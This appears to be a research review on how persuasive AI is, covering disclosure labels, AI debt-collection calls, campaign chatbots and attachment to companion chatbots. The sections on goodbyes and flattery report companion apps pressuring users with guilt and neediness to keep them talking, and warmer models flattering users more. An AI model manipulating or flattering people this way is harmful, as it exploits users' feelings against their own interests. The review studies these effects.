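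The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more). They differed by only 0.1 points from people who saw no label.

People had noticed the labels, since 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, as did 89% of those who saw the human one. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who didn't believe the label, the gap between the two labels grew to 1.8 points, still just within the range of chance. But this removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. If some of those 57 doubted the label because they thought the message was poor, excluding them would make the human label look more persuasive than it was.

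An AI label could leave a message's persuasive effect unchanged or reduce it by up to 3 points out of about 10. Older people responded about 3 points less to messages labeled as AI than to those labeled as human.

The experiment was a fairly easy test for AI. The researchers chose policies that people rarely discuss, so few participants had firm views, and the label "expert AI model" is flattering. They also collected the data in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. However, Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between their chatbot calling itself a human and calling itself an AI, even on the much more divisive subject of benefits for illegal immigrants.

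### Labels that do reduce belief

Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. In another experiment, people thought an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. These results are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, because people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness poorly predict how much it changes their views.

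Some experiments suggest that AI loses influence when people know it is a machine. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. Gallegos and colleagues cite a similar experiment on conspiracy beliefs in which the label made no significant difference, so the question is still open.

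In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An argument for flood defences can be just as good whoever wrote it, but a photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it. News headlines are probably like photographs in this respect, since readers usually have to take them on trust. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubt headlines with this label even when the headlines are true.

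### Experiments that hid who was typing

Several of the typed contests between AI and people did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not ask participants which they thought it was, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones.

AI may have gained some of its influence from readers who took it for a person. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the best estimate is that an AI label reduced the messages' effect by 1.0 point out of 9.7, or about 11%. If a label reduced the effect of a conversation by the same share, AI would lose about 1.5 of the 13.8 points by which it moved opinions in the study with the coached debaters, and its lead over them would shrink from 4.1 points to 2.6.

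At the worst end of the confidence interval, the label would reduce the effect by 30%, and AI would only tie with the coached debaters, though it would still move people by nearly 10 points. This calculation assumes that participants originally treated both kinds of partner alike. If many had already guessed that the partner who replied quickly and at length was a machine, telling them would reduce the effect by less.

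There is no similar way to adjust AI's lead in raising money for Save the Children. An AI label that hardly affects opinions might still affect donations if people give partly to avoid disappointing whoever is asking.

### Valuing care from a machine

Rubin and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2025) that people valued the same empathic reply less when told it came from AI. One plausible reason is that a person's sympathy is evidence that they have spent time on your trouble and been affected by it. If Fuchs is right that machines feel nothing, an AI's sympathy isn't evidence of this, however well phrased.

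Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, but they did not know it was an AI and might have rated it lower if they had. Lower ratings would not necessarily have made the AI less persuasive, since the skilled listeners in Santoro and colleagues' study were better liked but no more persuasive.

An AI can't look down on a debtor, because it can't care about them. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study of how people in 11 European countries reacted to scripted calls from a human or an AI voice assistant. Feeling less judged may be a relief to debtors, but it may also make them less likely to pay, since shame is one of the reasons people do.

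### Sales calls in 2019

The best-known evidence that disclosure makes AI less persuasive predates today's language models. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied calls offering borrowers an attractive loan renewal. According to the summary in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), AI callers that did not reveal they were AI sold as well as proficient human callers. When the AI disclosed this at the start of the call, its success rate fell by 80%, which would reduce ten sales per hundred customers to two.

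Customers rated the AI caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. The caller was an AI either way, so the drop must have come from the disclosure, not from a worse voice or a weaker offer.

But the disclosure came in the first moments of a sales call, when people are looking for a reason to hang up, so some customers may have stopped listening before they considered the loan. The result is also seven years old, and people have since become used to asking chatbots for advice. It can't be combined with the 2024 result on policy messages into a single estimate of how much disclosure reduces persuasion, because the two differ in date, medium and what people were asked to do.

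### Debt collectors

Choi and colleagues studied debt collection, where people have more reason to resist the request. A large Chinese consumer finance company used both human and AI callers to pursue borrowers who had missed a payment. The AI sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script, in a voice that people could easily recognise as synthetic.

Each month, the company randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts on which a borrower had fallen behind for the second time. Humans made all the calls for a random half of these debts. For the other half, the AI called from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then humans took over.

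The company's rules also created a natural experiment. Debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay stayed with the AI almost permanently, while humans took over larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers just above and just below 300 yuan should be much alike, so a sudden difference in repayment at that point is probably due to whether an AI or a human called.

The table shows how much less the company collected when it used AI, in percentage points of the overdue amount.

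| Day after the due date | AI for four days, then humans | AI almost permanently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 points less | 4 points less |
| 30 | 0.8 points less | 9 points less |
| 360 | 0.7 points less | about 5 points less |

In the randomised experiment, the gap reached 12 points on the fifth day and fell to 2 points by the tenth, after humans had taken over. The first figure for permanent AI is small partly because the AI was then also calling about 80% of borrowers just above the 300-yuan line.

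Some of the gap came from differences in calling practice rather than from how people feel about machines. Human callers phoned more often and were more likely to call a borrower's relatives or colleagues. But in April 2022 the company stopped all calls to these contacts before the fifth day, and the AI still collected 9.4 points less than humans over the first days. The longer wait between the AI's calls accounted for only about 1.7 points of the 9-point gap on the second day.

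The AI's poor conversation is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, 19 seconds shorter than human callers' calls, and it could handle only simple questions. People were no more likely to hang up on it within ten seconds than on a human, so they didn't simply refuse to talk to a machine. A modern language model with a natural voice might close much of the gap even if everyone knew it was a machine.

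Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Choi and colleagues compared them with borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced human. Those borrowers also paid less at first but caught up within days, which suggests that contact from a machine does lasting damage. However, their initial shortfalls were only 1 to 1.5 points, and the researchers acknowledge that a human as ineffective as the AI might have done the same harm.

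### Promises to a machine

Both the AI and the human callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay. Among borrowers answering their first call, about 44% made a promise to the AI, 21 percentage points fewer than to a human. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to the AI. By the end of the day, those who had promised the AI were 20 points less likely to have paid than those who had promised a human, even though the AI counted only promises to pay that same day and the human callers allowed until the end of the next day.

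People who promise to pay may have been more likely to pay anyway, so it also helps to compare them with people who had the same kind of caller but made no promise. After a call from a human, those who promised were 25 percentage points more likely to pay that day than those who didn't, but after a call from the AI the difference was only 13 points.

Part of this difference comes from errors in how the AI recorded promises. A research assistant read 200 transcripts and found a promise in 84 of the 100 calls that the AI had counted as promises, and in 5 of the 100 that it had not counted. If the errors were otherwise random, they would shrink the true difference to 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.79 of its size. The corrected figure for the AI is then 13 ÷ 0.79, or about 16 points, which is still well below 25.

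Human callers also reminded people of their promises sooner. For same-day reminders, they typically waited about an hour and a half, while the AI waited more than three and a half hours. Choi and colleagues' figures imply that the AI's longer delay reduced payments from people who had made promises to it by roughly 4% of the overdue amount, too little to explain most of the gap.

The remaining difference is consistent with people feeling less bound by a promise to a machine, but borrowers chose whether to promise, so the comparison isn't randomised. The researchers cite earlier work in which people did not feel guilty about exploiting machines and expected to feel less guilt about behaving unethically towards an AI. Human callers also differed from the AI in keeping a case for another day after winning a promise, so a borrower who broke it might have to explain himself to the person he had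 made it to.

### How people judge campaigns that use AI

Knowing that the speaker is a machine may also affect what people think of whoever sent it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposite side that wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or a chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade. People answered on scales from 1 to 7.

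| Effect of using a chatbot instead of a human | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Expected benefit of the outreach | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Perceived threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

The falls in acceptability equal 9 or 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. An openly persuasive aim made people feel much more threatened (by 0.87 in the US and 0.79 in the UK) than the chatbot did. People seem to object to the chatbot mainly because they think campaigns shouldn't work this way, rather than because it would put pressure on them.

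The chatbot did not make people less willing to take part. But average willingness was below the middle of the scale in both countries, which left limited room for it to fall, and people were responding to a description of a conversation, not having one. If the result holds in practice, a campaign could find that as many people talk to its bot as to its volunteers, and not notice that they think worse of it.

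In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people in both the US and the UK disliked the chatbot even when it aimed only to inform. Their objections to persuasion and to the machine added up in the US and partly overlapped in the UK, although the researchers had expected the combination to seem especially objectionable. The experiment did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and people might be more tolerant of a chatbot from their own side.

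### Someone who can be let down

A defender of the embodiment argument can use these results to make a narrower claim. Arguments may not need a living speaker, but people can owe something only to a being who can be let down, and a machine with no feelings and nothing at stake can't be. On this view, knowing that the speaker is a machine should barely weaken its arguments, but should make people feel much less bound by promises they make to it.

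The weak effect of labels on policy opinions, the broken promises to the AI debt collector, and Bohns's explanation of why people find it awkward to refuse a favour in person all fit this claim. Another result that Choi and colleagues cite fits it particularly well. Karlan, Morten and Zinman (2015) tested text messages reminding people to repay small loans, and only messages naming the bank manager who had dealt with the borrower improved repayment. These messages gave borrowers a particular person to disappoint, even though they included no face or voice.

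The sales calls fit less well with the idea that machines have less influence because people feel no obligation to them. Nobody owes a caller the purchase of a loan, yet disclosure reduced influence more there than anywhere else. Customers' doubts about the AI's knowledge are a simpler explanation. Bainbridge and colleagues' robot study is also a problem for the idea, since people complied more with the robot in the room than on video, even though they could not let it down in either case.

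The debt experiments count against a strong version of the claim. Borrowers owed the money to a company, which has no feelings either. After a year, those who spoke first to the AI had repaid almost as much as those who never spoke to it. The donation experiment can't settle the question, because even if donors had known they were talking to an AI, they could have felt an obligation to the children who would receive the money.

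Where lacking a body does make AI less persuasive, the effect depends on what the listener believes about the speaker. A typed message from someone known to be a person can create an obligation, and so presumably can one from a machine that passes for a person. A fairer test would use the same capable AI caller throughout and vary only who receives the promise, with some borrowers making it to the AI itself and others to a named employee who will check the account that evening. If people keep promises to the employee as often as promises made directly to a human, an AI that can't create an obligation to itself could still create one by speaking for a person.

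Better AI voices may also change how people treat human callers. Choi and colleagues point out that once people can't tell humans from machines over the phone, they may assume every caller is a machine. Human debt collectors would then lose some of their advantage, even though they still have bodies.

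## Companion chatbots and influence over time

In most experiments on AI persuasion, each person had only one conversation with the AI. A *companion chatbot*, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support over weeks or longer, may have had hundreds of conversations with the same person. If a shared history makes an AI more persuasive, single-conversation experiments understate how persuasive AI can be.

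For a companion chatbot to gain influence through a long relationship, people would have to bond with an AI that has no body, and the bond would have to make them more willing to believe it or do what it asks. A bond doesn't guarantee that willingness. There is good evidence that some people become attached to an AI through text alone, but very little about what the AI can then get them to do.

### Who turns to AI for company

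In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults. In the past year, a third had sought company, social contact or emotional support from AI. About 8% of all respondents did so every week and another 4% every day. These users mostly turned to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT (68%) rather than apps designed for companionship (5%). The sample matched the census for age, gender and race, but all respondents came from Prolific, so they probably spend more time online than most people. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions, a figure that includes those who have only tried one.

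Most conversations with ChatGPT are about something other than companionship. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations. Most users were neutral or focused on a task, and a small number produced a disproportionate share of the emotional talk. In a voluntary survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode.

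People who choose a dedicated companion app can become very close to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that users of Replika, an app that offers a single long-term AI companion, rated themselves closer to the AI than to anyone in their lives except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their AI below every human relationship. People with few close friends may be more likely to choose Replika, so the ratings don't show that the app caused the difference.

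The same review describes interviews with 14 Replika users who talked with the app every day, for anywhere from minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others talked with it over lunch or before bed. These users start the conversations themselves, whereas a campaign that texts strangers has to work hard to get even one reply.

### When companies change the AI

Some users grieve when a company alters or withdraws their AI. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users described reactions resembling grief after Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature in 2023. Later that year, Business Insider reported that people were mourning the AI lovers they lost when another app, Soulmate, shut down.

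OpenAI faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested that they had lost a friend or confidant, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. These users still had the same app and could type to a newer model, so they were mainly missing the way GPT-4o wrote. This suggests that people can bond with a partner that is neither alive nor visible.

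Public protests can't show how common such attachment is, because people who don't care stay silent. Some of the anger may also have been ordinary annoyance at losing a product that worked well. But in Phang and colleagues' survey, both ordinary and heavy users were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users found them slightly more distressing.

### Four weeks of typing or talking

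If bodily cues help people bond, an AI with a voice should create more attachment than one that only types. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial run by MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, or to talk with either a neutral, professional voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. They also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

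The researchers then compared the voice groups with the text group, adjusting for each person's starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot. Negative numbers mean a voice group scored lower than the text group.

| Outcome after four weeks | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale from 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
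| Compulsive or harmful use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

On these figures, people became slightly less attached to a chatbot they could hear. All the differences are statistically significant but tiny. If the coefficients are in the scales' units, the largest (−0.11) is equivalent to less than 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

Even this small advantage disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people than heavy users of text, and showed more signs of compulsive use. In all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier (a coefficient of 0.03) and more dependent on it (0.10). The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, though, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more.

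The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness could have come from the time of year. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a design that better accounts for such effects, in which people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika or doing an activity without AI. The study was about people's social lives, not whether Replika could persuade them of anything.

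### The trouble with adjusting for time

The coefficients in the table are weaker evidence than they appear because they adjust for the time people spent with the chatbot, which depended on the group they were in. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. The adjustment compares people in different groups who spent equally long with the chatbot, and those people may differ in other ways.

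Suppose half the people in each group are needy and will score 2.0 for dependence whatever they use, while the other half will score 1.4. The voice has no effect on dependence, but everyone finds it more enjoyable than typing:

| | Minutes a day by text | Minutes a day by voice | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needy people | 6 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Other people | 3 | 6 | 1.4 |

Text and voice users have the same average dependence, 1.7. But among people who spent six minutes a day, all the text users are needy and none of the voice users are. Adjusting for time spent therefore makes voice seem to lower dependence by 0.6 points, even though it had no effect on it.

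Fang and colleagues also adjusted for starting scores, which should remove part of this bias. However, they measured starting dependence after people had used the chatbot for a week. If one version created more dependence during that week, the adjustment would hide some of it.

Adjusting for time also leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping people talking. If the coefficient of 0.10 refers to one extra minute a day, the extra 1.8 minutes people spent with the engaging voice would be associated with 0.18 points more dependence, which is larger than the voice's apparent benefit of 0.11. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would include both effects. In an October 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any outcome.

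### Why typing can be more intimate

The difference between text and voice was clearer in the trial's transcripts. By the researchers' automated measures, people who typed disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke, and they more often shared problems or sought support. The text chatbot was also empathetic more often, in about 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

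Fang and colleagues suggest that people type things they would not say aloud where others might hear them. Text also lets people imagine whatever voice and personality suit them. The finding agrees with Iglesias and Packard's result that people prefer to confide in an AI by text. But the study isn't a clean test of voice against text, because the two voice versions had special instructions that changed what they said as well as how they sounded.

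The pattern is reversed in ordinary use, where Phang and colleagues found most emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in spoken ChatGPT conversations as in typed ones, based on 398,707 conversations. But people choose whether to speak or type, and those who want help with code or a cover letter will mostly type. When the researchers assigned people to one or the other, typing led to more emotional conversations. A voice therefore seems unnecessary for intimacy with an AI, even if many people who want intimacy choose to speak.

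### Turning the warmth up and down

The MIT and OpenAI trial varied how the AI communicated, but not how hard it tried to form a relationship. Kirk and colleagues varied that directly. They used a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a conversation. If *h* stands for the model's internal numbers at one layer and *v* for the vector, then

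steered *h* = *h* + λ*v*.

The researchers trained *v* so that adding it made the model behave like someone seeking a friendship, by joking, expressing emotion, confiding in the user and claiming to have had personal experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The multiplier λ sets the strength, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). Users could have more easily overridden an ordinary instruction to be friendly, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool.

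Nearly 2,000 British adults each talked with one of five versions of a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed their emotional lives and others debated government policy. The table shows how much higher the warm versions scored than the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions' lead |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |
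| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| Reliance on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | 2.5 |
| How helpful the AI was | 0.2 |

Every difference except the last is statistically significant. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so these results show that an AI's manner causes attachment, not just that people prone to attachment seek out warm chatbots. The AI had this effect without a voice, face or body.

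In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth, only 4 points more. They also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet they grew sadder about finishing, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose the AI. Kirk and colleagues compare this attachment to habits in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

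At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. They earned nothing for the extra time, but 44% said goodbye. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, although these were separate studies without random assignment between them.

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues think people may recoil when a machine is too emotional or claims experiences it can't have had. *CompanionSim* (2026) similarly found that, in an American sample, people liked chatbots slightly less and had less confidence in their competence when the chatbots behaved like companions. Claims about having a relationship with the user had the most consistent negative effect. If an AI can form a bond without pretending to have had a human life, and pretending may even weaken that bond, then lacking a lived body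 matters less than the embodiment argument implies.

### A shared past may matter less than it seems

Kirk and colleagues also gave half the participants an AI that remembered earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without this feature. But memory had little effect on attachment. It made the AI seem about 3 points more like a friend and didn't change how much people liked it. Warm versions seemed to people to remember them even without the memory feature.

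*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also casts doubt on how much attachment depends on a particular partner. People who already had AI companions talked for a month with a plain chatbot not designed for companionship. Their feelings about their own companion predicted their feelings about the new chatbot, and from the third week they responded to both in much the same way.

People rarely transfer a friendship from one person to another this easily. If attachment to AI depends largely on the user's habits and the AI's manner, a company or campaign might not need years to build it, because it could offer a new chatbot to people who are used to bonding with one. The study didn't test whether these people would also take the new chatbot's advice.

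### From attachment to influence

Kirk and colleagues' closest measure of influence is reliance. They asked people whether they had used the AI's information or acted on its advice that week, and whether they wished they could talk to it between sessions. The warm versions raised the combined score by only 2.7 points, much less than they raised the feeling of being understood. Evidently, this kind of bond can grow without a comparable increase in how much people act on what the AI tells them.

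Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points. This is weak evidence that intimacy creates influence, because talking about a difficult boss also gets someone advice they can use the next day, which debating taxation mostly doesn't.

The warm versions changed one set of beliefs, about whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. After a month, people who had used them gave answers about 5 points higher on these questions. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The change seems to need repeated contact, and it may not extend to other subjects. An AI that expresses emotion every day provides what looks like direct evidence that it has feelings, but it has no similar evidence to provide on a subject such as congestion charges.

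In the tests most relevant here, people in the same trial discussed moral dilemmas with the AI each week, and it talked with them about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity and about staying in the study. Kirk and colleagues reserved the results for a separate paper. With about 800 people using warm versions and 800 using cold ones, the trial could reliably detect an effect of the relationship on persuasion as small as 0.14 standard deviations, or 3.5 points on a typical 0 to 100 scale.

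Any such effect would add to the influence an AI can have on people in a first conversation, such as getting them to sign petitions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But repeated contact would not necessarily make an AI more persuasive. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, an AI that sometimes misled people lost much of its advantage within ten questions.

The whale character in Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's trial still influenced product choices after two months, and some people had talked with it again during that time. But no group talked with a different character each time, so the trial can't show whether familiarity made the whale more persuasive.

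### Apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps already try to influence their users in at least one way, by discouraging them from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with each of six popular apps and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies per app and checked them for emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

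The researchers found pressure in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 27% of Character.AI's and 14% of Chai's, an average of 37%. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and including it lowers the average to 31%. The pressure came after only four exchanges, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye picked from a list. The AI gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

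| AI's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The user owes it an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, even though the chatbot had no voice, face or body. But much of the time, people were taking longer to leave rather than deciding to stay. In 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. The ordinary farewell also gave people nothing to answer, while "one more thing" left them waiting to hear what it was. Curiosity explained why that reply worked, and anger explained some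 of the extra messages after the other tactics, but guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect.

About 43% of the people who continued the conversation were polite to the AI, and some softened their exit as if to spare its feelings. This took about a minute of their time. The absence of guilt is consistent with people feeling little obligation to a machine, though a 15-minute acquaintance wouldn't create much obligation between humans either.

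Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5 minutes of earlier conversation with 15. The promise of one more thing worked equally well after both. This shows that this kind of influence doesn't require a bond, though a bond could still strengthen it. De Freitas and colleagues point out that much longer or more intimate relationships might strengthen tactics that depend on guilt.

Pushy replies can also make people want to quit an app. On a 0 to 100 scale, people who read the exchange with the pretend grab rated their intention to stop using such an app at 74, compared with 70 for the needy reply and 46 for a neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing scored 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye, even though it had kept people talking longest. A company that wanted to keep users talking would have little commercial reason to avoid making that promise.

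### Flattery

An AI can also keep people's affection by agreeing with them. When Kirk and colleagues raised their model's warmth setting from λ = −1.5 to λ = +1.5, the share of flattering or agreeable answers it gave on standard tests rose from 37% to 89%. They used a narrower range with participants, but the trend suggests that warmer companions will tend to flatter more.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a longer field study, summarizes two sets of experiments on AI flattery, by Rathje and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2026). According to its summary, users often prefer an AI that validates them, even when it makes their attitudes more extreme, makes them more confident or dependent, or leaves them less inclined to behave considerately towards others.

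A flattering AI moves people further in the direction they already lean, whereas the AI in the debate experiments moved people towards a position it had been told to defend. For example, a woman who half believes that her sister has wronged her may become certain of it after an hour with a sympathetic chatbot, even though nobody told the chatbot to convince her.

Flattery may even hinder deliberate persuasion. A companion that has agreed with someone for months will seem out of character if it starts arguing for the other side, and users have objected strongly to sudden changes in their companions. It could still influence the person without disagreeing, by bringing up new subjects on which they have no firm view or by encouraging them to act on views they already hold.

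### Allegations in court

Families have sued AI companies over serious harm to users, including young people who died. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving Character.AI and Chai, and the plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that OpenAI put user engagement ahead of safety. In the best-known case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go forward in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true, because a judge assumes they are at that stage, and the settlement left the question undecided.

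Even a verdict against a company might be weak evidence of influence, because a court could hold the company responsible for failing to protect a vulnerable user, or for designing an unsafe product, without deciding that the user's attachment gave the AI power over what they did. The cases are a reason to study the most attached users, who may be too rare to affect the averages in an experiment on users in general.

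### A text from a friend

One reason to doubt the power of companion chatbots is that human ties may be stronger. Schein and colleagues (2021) provide some of the best evidence in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, which covers the American midterm elections of 2018. They studied Outvote, an app that helped people text their friends to encourage voting, and estimated that a friend's message raised turnout by about 8 percentage points. Ordinary campaign texts raised it by 0.25 points in the same elections. The friend-to-friend estimate is imprecise, and it relies on statistical assumptions because users could choose whom to text.

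The friend was no more physically present in that exchange than a chatbot would have been. The text may have worked because the recipient trusted the sender, or because the sender might ask about it the next time they met. An AI companion can also ask, but it can't bring it up in front of mutual friends. And if people feel less bound by promises to a machine, as the debt collection experiment suggests, its question would have less effect.

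The reply is probably right for most people, since ChatGPT users feel closer to the people in their lives than to the AI. It is less convincing for the Replika users who felt closer to their companion than to their close friends, because nobody has compared what a companion and a friend could each get them to do. Unlike a friend with other things to do, a companion is also available whenever the person is bored or upset, and one company can run companions for millions of people.

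### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to show whether the same request works better when it comes from an AI someone has become attached to. Kirk and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing warm and cold versions of an AI. But a warm AI might persuade people better simply because friendliness helps, even in a first conversation.

To separate the effect of familiarity from that of a warm manner, researchers could have everyone talk with a warm AI for a month, then randomly assign each person to receive a request from either that AI or an unfamiliar one with the same manner and arguments. A third group could get the same request by text from a human friend. The researchers would need to measure opinions and actions separately. They would also need to count how many people open an unexpected message, since a companion's advantage over a stranger may be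 greatest at that step.

The request would also have to put something significant at stake. Dreyfus thought that physical closeness mattered for trusting someone to put our interests ahead of their own, and giving a few pence to charity requires little of that trust. Researchers can't ethically have a companion chatbot talk a lonely person into a bad loan, but they could test whether people follow its advice over a stranger's when choosing between two real savings accounts, and reimburse any loss.
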